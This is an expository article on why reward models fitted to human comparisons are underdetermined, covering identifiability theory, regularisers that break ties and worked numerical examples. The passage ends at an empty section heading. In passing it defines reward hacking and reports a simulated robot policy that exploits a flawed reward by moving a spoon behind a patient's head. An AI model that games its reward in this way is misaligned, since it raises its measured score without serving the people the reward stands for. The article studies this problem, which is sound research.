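# Underdetermined reward models and the auxiliary signals that resolve their ambiguity

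## What a reward model is and why its training data leave it open

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, giving higher numbers to behaviour that people would judge better. In language-model training, the behaviour is a response y to a prompt x, and the reward model is a function r(x, y). Developers usually fit it to comparisons in which a person has picked the better of two responses, then use its scores in place of human judgments to train or steer another model. Many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well. The reward model is then underdetermined, meaning that something other than the comparisons determines which of these functions training produces.

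### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from comparisons because people have no natural unit for grading a paragraph but can reliably pick the better of two, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. In a typical example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline. The other recommends saying that you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. An annotator marks the polite one as better, and the dataset gains one entry consisting of the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The annotator may be a person or a carefully prompted language model, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), and some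 datasets mix the two.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from discrete choice theory, which economists have long used to model choices such as whether commuters take the bus or drive. The theory assumes that a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks the option that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability of each choice is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in rewards. The size of a gap therefore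 reflects how consistently people choose. If annotators always agreed on a pair, training would push its two scores apart without limit.

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair the loss is

−log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which comes to about 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points above the other and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points below. The training run minimises the average over all pairs. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the general loss with one further term, a regulariser, which penalises some solutions whatever the labels are.

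A reward model is nearly always a converted language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how developers take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs a single number for each token. They keep only the number at the last token of the response. The new layer starts from scratch, but the layers beneath it start with weights that already encode a great deal about text before training on comparisons begins.

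### From a score to a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is the response y, so the policy is π(y | x). The reward model is used to improve this policy.

The simplest way to do so leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore requires n generations. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on how far this moves the output from the policy's original distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the log-ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n,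 or about 1.8 for n = 16, so even a fairly large n keeps the output close to the original distribution.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards the high scorers. Developers almost never maximise the score alone. They subtract a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is typically the same model after fine-tuning on example answers:

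maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For a given reward function this problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues write as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another becomes e², or about 7.4, times likelier relative to it than before. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

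Rawat explains that the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting to where the reward model is unreliable. There, the policy can raise its measured reward without improving the quality that the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that it also restricts the policy where the reward model is right.

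This is still the standard recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a September 2026 edition, builds its account of post-training around it. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, rearranges the formula for π* so that the policy's own log-probabilities stand in for the reward, without a separate reward model. It still has the problem described below because, as Rawat observes, it too recovers only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of comparison in the data.

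### An older problem

The difficulty first came up some years before language models, in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

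Their remedy was to pick, from that set, a reward function that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from inferior ones. This heuristic is sensible, but it comes from outside the data on the expert's behaviour. That makes it an early example of an auxiliary signal, which is anything besides the main feedback that favours some of the equally good reward functions over others.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general account of how far data can determine a reward function in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would determine it only up to a known set of changes. A change that leaves the probabilities of the data the same is called an invariance. Skalse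 and colleagues also note that ambiguity does not matter if all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy. Whether a reward model is determined enough therefore depends on its intended use.

Research on ordinary supervised learning has a related concept, underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on new kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues compare such a pipeline to a system of linear equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than independent equations. If developers select only on held-out accuracy, the choice among equally accurate models is arbitrary and can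 depend on details that nobody meant as decisions about behaviour, such as the random seed or the schedule of step sizes. Underspecification describes what an actual pipeline with finite data leaves undetermined, whereas identifiability concerns what infinite data could determine in principle. Eisenstein and colleagues applied the concept of underspecification to reward models.

### Three sources of ambiguity

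Some of the ambiguity comes from the loss function. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so if every answer to the question about the professor's email scored five points higher, the model would predict the same choices. Collecting more comparisons cannot remove this ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues state that in general no unique reward function maximises the likelihood, though one does once the reward of some reference response is known. The ambiguity is harmless for a single policy, because the extra five points multiply both the numerator of the formula for π* and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

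A second source of ambiguity is behaviour that the data never cover. If annotators compared only short emails in English, two reward models can agree on all of them and still disagree completely about a ten-page reply. Fixing the score of a reference response helps only in part, because it determines another response's score only if a chain of comparisons links the two. A neural network will still score the ten-page reply, but that score is an extrapolation that the comparisons neither support nor contradict. The gap matters more because optimisation moves policies away from the kinds of responses that annotators compared. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the inputs to the reward model shift as the policy improves against it.

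The remaining source of ambiguity lies inside the region the data cover, in features that always occur together. Casper and colleagues mention the link between sounding confident and being correct. If every correct answer in the data sounds confident and every wrong one sounds hesitant, a reward for confidence fits the labels as well as a reward for correctness. Suppose the score is a · correct + b · confident, where each feature equals 1 or 0. Since the two features are always equal in the data, the loss depends only on the sum a + b. The pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) therefore fit equally well, but they give a confident wrong answer scores of 0, 2 and 1 respectively.

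One could call this another failure of coverage, since the data lack a combination of features, and D'Amour and colleagues describe it in much those terms. It deserves separate treatment because it is harder to notice. A huge, varied dataset may contain plenty of examples of each feature but none that tell the features apart. In real data the overlap is seldom total, but then the only evidence is a handful of exceptions, and a finite training run may learn little from them.

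These gaps need different auxiliary signals. A rule about the overall level of the scores is enough to fix a free constant, and a small regulariser can provide one. Settling the reward model's behaviour outside the data requires either new labels or a prior, which is a preference among reward functions that exists before any feedback. Pretrained weights carry such a prior. Separating entangled features requires a signal that bears on only one of them, such as a label for correctness alone or a second task that only correctness helps with. Assumptions about how the annotator makes choices can also rule out some reward functions. The KL penalty is a regulariser too, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity because it restrains the policy after the reward function has been chosen.

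### When the feedback itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the right reward function is among the best fits. Under ambiguity, it fits as well as the alternatives, and a small auxiliary signal can break the tie. Misspecification occurs when the feedback, or the assumed model of how people give it, makes a wrong reward function fit better than the right one. More feedback of the same kind then makes the wrong choice more certain.

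Ambiguous data and misleading data can produce similar faults in a reward model. If a reward model overvalues confidence because the annotators never saw a confident mistake, the data were ambiguous. If the annotators saw many confident mistakes and preferred them because the tone persuaded them, the data were misleading, and the reward model has fitted them correctly. Casper and colleagues treat these as separate problems. They class poor generalisation from correctly labelled data as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within the existing framework. They class the attempt to represent one person's values, or a whole society's, with a single reward function as a fundamental limitation.

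D'Amour and colleagues suggest telling the cases apart by comparing models from repeated training runs. If the training problem itself favors a wrong solution, the models should share the same defect, whereas an underspecified pipeline yields models whose defects vary from run to run. Variation is therefore good evidence of ambiguity, but agreement is weaker evidence against it, since runs that start from the same pretrained weights may settle on the same wrong solution even if the data did not force it.

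An example from Casper and colleagues shows how little a tie-breaker could do about misleading feedback. Actions of type A are worth 1, and the evaluator always recognises this. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. A therefore wins 60% of direct comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit scores A above B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. More comparisons would only make this estimate more precise. A regulariser strong enough to reverse the order would have to override the feedback, and whoever set it would already need to know that B was better.

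## Which reward functions comparisons and demonstrations cannot tell apart

Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even if people choose exactly as the learning algorithm assumes and developers can collect unlimited choices. The amount depends on the kind of data. Skalse and colleagues worked it out for most of the data sources in common use, including demonstrations, in which the algorithm learns from a person's actions, and several forms of comparison.

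### Data sources and uses as functions of the reward

They treat a data source as a function f that takes the true reward function r and returns the data the source would produce. For noisy comparisons, f(r) is the complete list of choice probabilities, and for demonstrations it is the demonstrator's policy. Reward functions with the same output form a class, and no amount of data from that source can tell members of the same class apart.

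The intended use of the reward is a function too. Call it g. It might take a reward function and return an optimal policy, for instance. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions in a class give the same result in that use, that is, if

f(r1) = f(r2) implies g(r1) = g(r2).

A team that only wants the best of several responses can ignore whether a reward function's scores have been doubled, but if a team discards every response scoring below 3, doubling the scores changes which responses it keeps.

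If g is a second data source, the same condition means that f leaves the reward function no more ambiguous than g does. This gives a partial ordering of data sources, since in some pairs each source distinguishes reward functions that the other cannot. Processing the data can never reduce the ambiguity. If an algorithm first converts its demonstrations into estimates of how good each action is, it cannot later recover anything about the reward that those estimates leave out.

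### Four changes to a reward function

Most of this theory concerns agents that act over several steps. In a state s, the agent takes an action a and moves to a next state s′, possibly at random, and the reward r(s, a, s′) can depend on all three. A trajectory is a whole run from a starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of a trajectory. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, with each reward weighted γ times as much as the one before it, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. A language model's response fits this scheme if each token is an action and the text so far is the state.

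Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, moves reward between the steps of a run. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state (zero for states where the run ends) and sets

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With a discount of 0.9, a two-step run with rewards (0, 10) has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Giving the middle state a potential of 5, and the start and end a potential of 0, changes the first reward to 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second to 10 − 5 = 5. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The potential adds 0.9 × 5 to the first reward and subtracts 5 from the second, and the two changes cancel because the second reward is discounted by 0.9.

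Over a complete run, only the starting state's potential affects the return. If that potential is 2, every run from that state loses 2 from its return, so a return of 9 becomes 7. Behaviour also stays the same, because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). Similarly, judgments of whole text responses do not determine how much of the score belongs to each sentence.

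When an action can have several outcomes, redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for the individual outcomes but keeps their average. If an action leads to two states with probability 0.5 each, rewards of (1, 1) and (10, −8) both average 1, and an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to treat them differently. Redistribution also permits any change to the reward for an impossible transition, since it has no weight in the average.

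Positive scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Masking lets the rewards for some set of transitions take any values. In the theorems, these are either impossible transitions or transitions that no run from a starting state can reach. The theorems assume that unlimited data eventually cover everything reachable, so gaps in a finite dataset's coverage add further ambiguity.

### What each kind of data leaves open

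The results depend on assumptions about how people act and choose. An optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest long-run value. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes takes a worse one, with a probability that falls exponentially with the value lost. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with returns in place of scores. In noiseless comparisons, the person always picks the option with the higher return.

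| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that remain possible | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal in every state | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible transitions | Yes |
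| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with one common potential for all starting states; masking of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and masking of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least shaping with one common starting potential, positive scaling and masking of unreachable transitions; the full extent is unknown | Not always |

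The entry for optimal behaviour assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action that never appears must then be suboptimal, which rules out the reward of zero everywhere that troubled Ng and Russell. The two rows on behaviour also assume that the observer has seen the policy in every state. Recorded runs give no information about states the demonstrator could not reach, and they also leave out the many reachable states that an optimal demonstrator avoids.

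Other researchers have reached the result on Boltzmann-rational behaviour by different routes, mostly for a closely related model in which the demonstrator balances reward against randomness in its choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work in econometrics by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and colleagues in 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite environments to very general, possibly continuous ones, where unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes on events with probability zero under the expert's policy. Redistribution does not arise in these versions because the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the outcome.

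During training, the likelihood is flat in these directions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that adding a potential shifts all the action scores in a state equally, so the likelihood of the demonstrations does not change. The method then imposes a normalisation to pick one of the equivalent reward functions.

The strong result in the row for noisy comparisons of fragments depends on some unusual comparisons. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. Many answers to that comparison from the same person reveal the step's reward directly. If annotators only compared fragments of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward of every step would leave all their choices unchanged, so the data could not determine that constant.

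Comparisons of full trajectories have a similar limit. Their row in the table assumes that annotators also compare trajectories that begin in different states, which links the potentials of those states. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own potential, which is the free per-prompt constant in the Bradley-Terry model.

### Why noisy choices can reveal more than noiseless ones

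It seems backwards that people who make mistakes should be more informative than people who don't. The reason is the link that the Bradley-Terry model makes between consistency and the size of a gap. Skalse and colleagues write the noise with a parameter β, which sets how sharply choices respond to returns. If P is the probability that someone prefers a single step to the empty fragment, then the reward of that step is

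r = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)).

A person who never makes mistakes picks the step every time, whether its reward is 1 or 3, so their choices show only that the reward is positive.

Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which may not be enough to determine the best choice when chance is involved. Suppose a run ends in one of three outcomes, with true rewards of 0, 4 and 10. Rewards of 0, 6 and 10 would produce the same noiseless comparisons. Suppose the agent must then choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the other two. The coin flip is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice under the first set of rewards but not under the second. A policy trained on the wrong set would get this choice wrong however many comparisons the developers had collected, which is why noiseless comparisons fail the test in the table.

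The developers could also learn about the relative sizes of rewards without relying on noise, by asking people about the coin flip itself. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between gambles over whole runs determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and changes to unreachable transitions. This follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem. Occasionally, comparisons without gambles also reveal the ratio between two rewards. If one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 1.9 and the discount is 0.9, then taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once. A noiseless annotator who reports that tie has fixed the ratio.

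The advantage of noisy choices depends heavily on the assumed noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. The data must contain each pair often enough to give its exact choice probability, and mistakes must become rarer as the gap in reward grows, in exactly the way assumed. If people misclicked on 10% of comparisons regardless of the gap, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would both give a choice rate of 90%, and we could recover only the order of the rewards. Doubling β while halving every reward also leaves all the probabilities the same, so if β is unknown, the data cannot determine the scale of the rewards. The formula would change altogether if people judged a run by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available.

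Recent papers loosen the assumptions further and find more ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward times the person's attention to the pair, plus a default leaning towards one option. If all three can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward function can fit any set of choice probabilities. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. With attention set to 1, A might be better by 1 point and the person might have no default leaning, or B might be better by 1 point and the person might have a leaning of 2 towards A. The paper argues that neither more passively collected labels, nor a larger reward model, nor a Bayesian prior over rewards can recover the right answer by itself. A prior would still favour one explanation, but the labels support all of them equally. Few would accept that people's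 leanings are this arbitrary, but the extreme case shows how much of the information in noisy choices comes from the model of the chooser. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds that even a milder relaxation, learning a separate noise level for each response, adds an invariance beyond the familiar additive constant.

Pooling annotators' comparisons loses information in a different way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that, because the sigmoid is curved, groups of people with different rewards can produce identical win rates yet differ in how much they would gain overall. Suppose that every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that a third of them prefer B to A by 3.2 points while the other two thirds prefer A to B by 1 point. A wins 4% of comparisons in the first group and 73% in the second, or 50% altogether.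 A population indifferent between A and B would also give 50%. The pooled win rate therefore can't distinguish the two populations, even though B is better by 0.4 points on average in the divided one.

People sometimes can't choose between two options, for example because one is faster and the other is safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let annotators mark such pairs as incomparable and assume that annotators score each option separately on every objective. In their model, a clear preference becomes more likely as the sum of the score differences grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as their spread grows, at a rate set by a sensitivity parameter. They note that adding a constant to the reward is then no longer the only change that leaves these probabilities the same.

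Their formula shows how this could matter. Suppose one car journey beats another by 3 points on speed and 1 point on safety. Differences of 5 and −1 have the same sum and three times the spread, so they give exactly the same probabilities if the sensitivity is a third as large. An algorithm that has to learn the sensitivity from the same labels can therefore stretch all the scores in this way without fitting any worse. The first journey is better on both counts under the original scores but less safe under the stretched ones.

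### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

For many purposes, none of these changes matters as long as the agent stays in the environment where the data came from. Four of the six rows in the table are enough for an optimal policy. But reinforcement learning rarely finds an optimal policy in practice, so a developer would also like to know that the learned reward ranks imperfect policies correctly. Otherwise, an improvement in measured reward may not be a real improvement.

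Optimal demonstrations do not guarantee this. If three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, an optimal expert always takes the first. The expert would do the same if they were worth 1, 0 and 0.9, so the demonstrations fit both reward functions. If an agent is trained on the second function and learns to take the second-best action instead of the best, it takes the third action, whose true reward is 0.

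Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution, so it also determines the full ranking. An algorithm with unlimited demonstrations of this kind and a correct model of the demonstrator will converge to a reward function that ranks every policy as the true one does. Here too, the demonstrator's mistakes provide information that perfect behaviour does not, because they show how bad each inferior action is.

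Real data will leave some error in a learned reward function, so researchers need a way to measure how far it is from the true one. Comparing their values directly is misleading. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

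Skalse and Abate therefore define a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that first remove the harmless differences. One version takes the reward of each transition, subtracts the value of the current state, adds the discounted value of the next state, and averages the result over the possible next states. This makes reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution identical. The metric then brings the results to a common scale and measures the distance between them. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward cannot lose much as measured by the other, while a large distance means that it will lose a lot in at least one case. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. However, these guarantees hold for a given environment and discount, and developers often train a reward in one environment and use it in another.

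### Moving the reward to another environment

An action might lead to two states with probability 0.5 each. Rewards of (1, 1) and (10, −8) for those states both average 1, so no demonstration in that environment can distinguish them. In a slightly different environment, where the second state has probability 0.9, (1, 1) still averages 1, but (10, −8) averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. An agent that behaved the same way under both rewards would now take the action under the first and avoid it under the second.

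Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any change in the transition probabilities, there is a second reward function that differs from the true one only by redistribution in the old environment, but whose average in the new environment can be any number for every state and action whose probabilities changed. In their short proof, the second reward function has to satisfy two linear equations, one for its old average and one for its new average. These equations never conflict because the old and new probabilities are different distributions. In the example, rewards of (−122.75, 124.75) keep the old average at 1 and raise the new one to 100.

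The theorem applies to every data source that does not reveal redistribution, including demonstrations from optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. It is strong partly because it sets no limit on the size of the rewards. To bring the average down to −6.2 when the probability of the second state rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, the rewards would have to be 361 and −359. If developers know that the rewards for the two outcomes can't differ by more than 2, a shift of 0.01 in probability moves the average by at most 0.02. A bound on the reward therefore gives some protection against small changes in the environment, but much less against large ones.

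The result also requires rewards that depend on the successor state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it cannot assign different values to the two outcomes, so redistribution alone can't change anything. Many papers restrict rewards this way for convenience. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the task is to infer somebody's preferences, this restriction is a substantive assumption that the person does not care which outcome occurs at that step.

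Even then, transfer can fail in a milder way. With rewards of this restricted form, shaping has to use the average potential of the next state, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, and that average depends on the old transition probabilities. For example, a risky action might give no immediate reward and lead with probability 0.5 to a state worth 10, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With a discount of 0.9, the action is worth 4.5. A shaped reward could instead give the 4.5 immediately and nothing later, and the demonstrations would be the same. If the probability of reaching the good state then falls to 0.1, the action is worth only 0.9, but the shaped reward still gives 4.5, so an agent using it would choose the risky action over a safe alternative worth 2.

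Comparisons do better here than demonstrations. People who compare completed runs see which outcome occurred, so their choices distinguish (1, 1) from (10, −8). Noisy comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward on everything reachable, up to shaping with the same potential at every starting state. When the reward can depend on the next state, this shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, provided that the discount stays the same. The remaining danger is that the new environment makes reachable what used to be unreachable, and no data source offers a guarantee there. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions to others.

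When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are deterministic, because the model appends each token to the text. They become stochastic when users reply or tools return results. The transition probabilities then depend on the users and tools, and can change after the reward model has been trained.

### Combining two sources

Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources separates some reward functions that the other cannot, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either one alone. Any change to the reward function that is invisible in the combined data must be invisible in both sources, so combining them never adds ambiguity. For each source, there is also some change that is invisible in it but visible in the other, and the combined data excludes that change.

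In the two numerical examples, knowing the exact long-run value of every action resolves one ambiguity, and knowing the exact return of every complete run resolves the other. Action values are averages over outcomes, so they are the same for (1, 1) and (10, −8), but the returns of individual runs differ. The rewards (0, 10) and (4.5, 5) both give a return of 9, but the last action is worth 10 in the first case and 5 in the second.

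A more practical combination pairs noiseless fragment comparisons with demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational agent. The comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward, but the demonstrations do if β is known, because the agent makes fewer mistakes when larger rewards are at stake. The comparisons rule out the shaping and redistribution that the demonstrations alone would allow.

The theorem is less useful when one data source already contains all the information in the other. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, so demonstrations add nothing in the limit of unlimited data, though they may still help considerably when the dataset is small. Skalse and colleagues concede that most data sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment. They see more promise in data from several environments, because a redistribution of reward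 that preserves the average in one environment will usually change it in another.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test for harmless ambiguity is qualitative. A source of feedback fails if any two rewards that fit it give different results, even if the difference is trivial. They add that the test is hard to carry out except for simple kinds of feedback and simple uses. They instead start with the set of all rewards that fit the feedback, which is the intersection of the sets that fit each demonstration or comparison. They then choose the output whose worst error over this set is smallest, and report that error as a measure of how uninformative the feedback is for the intended use.

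In a small simulation, a car meets balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road, and Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. An algorithm that doesn't know these values must estimate how much better, by Alice's standards, it is to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The algorithm receives six demonstrations and comparisons in total, all consistent with Alice's values, but the rewards that fit them still allow any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the set, as Lazzati and Metelli say most existing methods do, could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

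The range includes zero, so even with two kinds of demonstration and comparison data combined, the feedback did not determine which way Alice would prefer the car to steer. This is a toy problem with only three unknown numbers and no noise, and six answers are few.

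## Why a small signal can decide between equally good fits

Suppose that every comparison in a dataset sets a long correct answer against a short wrong one, and that annotators pick the long correct one 90% of the time. A simple reward model adds w_correct to an answer's score if the answer is correct and w_length if it is long. The gap between the two scores is then w_correct + w_length in every pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the sigmoid of that gap is 0.9, which requires

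w_correct + w_length = ln 9 = 2.197.

As with correctness and confidence earlier, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Every pair of weights on this line gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.325 per comparison. But the score of a short correct answer minus that of a long wrong one is w_correct − w_length, which varies along the line. Training must still return one point on the line, and a signal too weak to matter anywhere else can determine which.

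### The selection result

Let L(θ) be the loss on the comparisons for parameters θ, and let A(θ) be a nonnegative penalty. Training minimises L + λA, where λ is a small positive number. As λ goes to 0, the solutions approach the parameters with the smallest A among those that minimise L.

Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, prove this under mild conditions. L and A must be continuous, and L must have at least one minimiser. L + λA must have a minimiser θ_λ for each λ, and these minimisers must stay bounded as λ shrinks. They also assume θ_λ is unique, though the proof works without this assumption.

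The proof takes a few lines. Let L* be the minimum of L, and let θ̄ be any parameters that reach it. Since θ_λ minimises the penalised loss, it does at least as well as θ̄:

L(θ_λ) + λA(θ_λ) ≤ L* + λA(θ̄).

L(θ_λ) cannot be below L*, so A(θ_λ) ≤ A(θ̄). Because A is never negative, L(θ_λ) ≤ L* + λA(θ̄), which goes to L* as λ goes to 0. By continuity, any limit of θ_λ minimises L and has a penalty no larger than A(θ̄). Since θ̄ could be any minimiser of L, the limit has the smallest penalty of any minimiser.

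With the ridge penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, the limit is the solution with the smallest such sum. *Accelerated Inertial Gradient Algorithms with Vanishing Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) calls this result well known. For neural networks, where several solutions may tie even on the penalty, *Convergence rates for Tikhonov regularization on compact sets* (2025) proves that every convergent sequence of penalised solutions approaches one of the solutions nearest to a point chosen in advance.

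Slopes explain why the size of λ matters so little. At a smooth minimum, the slopes of L and λA cancel in every direction:

∇L(θ_λ) + λ∇A(θ_λ) = 0.

In the example, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves L unchanged. Because L has no slope in that direction, the slope of A along it must be zero at the solution, and this condition does not depend on λ. L curves upward across the line of best fits, so the penalty shifts the solution in that direction only by about λ times the slope of A, divided by the curvature of L.

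The choice among the best fits therefore depends only on how the penalty varies among them. Multiplying A by a thousand does not change the limit, and neither does adding a term that is the same for every best fit. Whittle and colleagues use this to show that, for a linear model, infinitely many quadratic penalties select the same solution. In the example, a penalty on (w_correct + w_length)² would not favor any solution over another, because its value is the same everywhere on the line.

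L would have no minimiser if annotators always picked the long correct answer, because no finite gap in scores would be the best fit.

### Three reward models from one dataset

With a ridge penalty, A = w_correct² + w_length², and the slope of A along the line is zero only where the two weights are equal. They are therefore equal at every λ, which affects only their sum. Each weight is 1.00 at λ = 0.01, 1.09 at λ = 0.001, and approaches 1.10 as λ approaches 0.

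A penalty on the length weight alone, A = w_length², gives w_length = 0 and w_correct = 2.197. Here the penalty does not worsen the fit, so the solution is the same for any positive λ.

Without a penalty, the learned weights depend on where training starts. Suppose training starts at w_length = 2 and w_correct = 0. Both weights receive the same gradient in every pair, so gradient descent moves them by equal amounts and their difference stays at 2. Their sum has to rise from 2 to 2.197, so each weight gains about 0.10.

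| What breaks the tie | w_correct | w_length | Score of short correct answer minus long wrong one | Predicted chance that the short correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 50% |
| Penalty on the length weight | 2.197 | 0 | +2.197 | 90% |
| No penalty, start at w_length = 2, w_correct = 0 | 0.10 | 2.10 | −2.0 | 12% |

Held-out comparisons from the same source could not distinguish these three reward models.

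The even split under ridge depends on the units of the features, so it isn't a neutral compromise. If the length feature equals 2 for a long answer instead of 1, a smaller weight on length produces the same gap in scores, so fitting the data with length incurs a smaller penalty. Length then accounts for 1.76 of the gap and correctness for only 0.44, and the long wrong answer scores 1.32 higher than the short correct one.

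Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found similar failures in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons, labelled according to a known true reward, predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth is closely related to the absolute distance. The reward model relied on the signed distance, which keeps improving as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. A policy trained on this reward model moved the spoon behind the head and earned an average true reward of −27, compared with 129 for a policy trained on the true reward.

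The ambiguity in these experiments was probably only partial. In another task, where an arm reaches for a target, removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the resulting policy and slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons. Tien and colleagues infer that the data contained some evidence against the irrelevant features.

### A few pairs that separate the features

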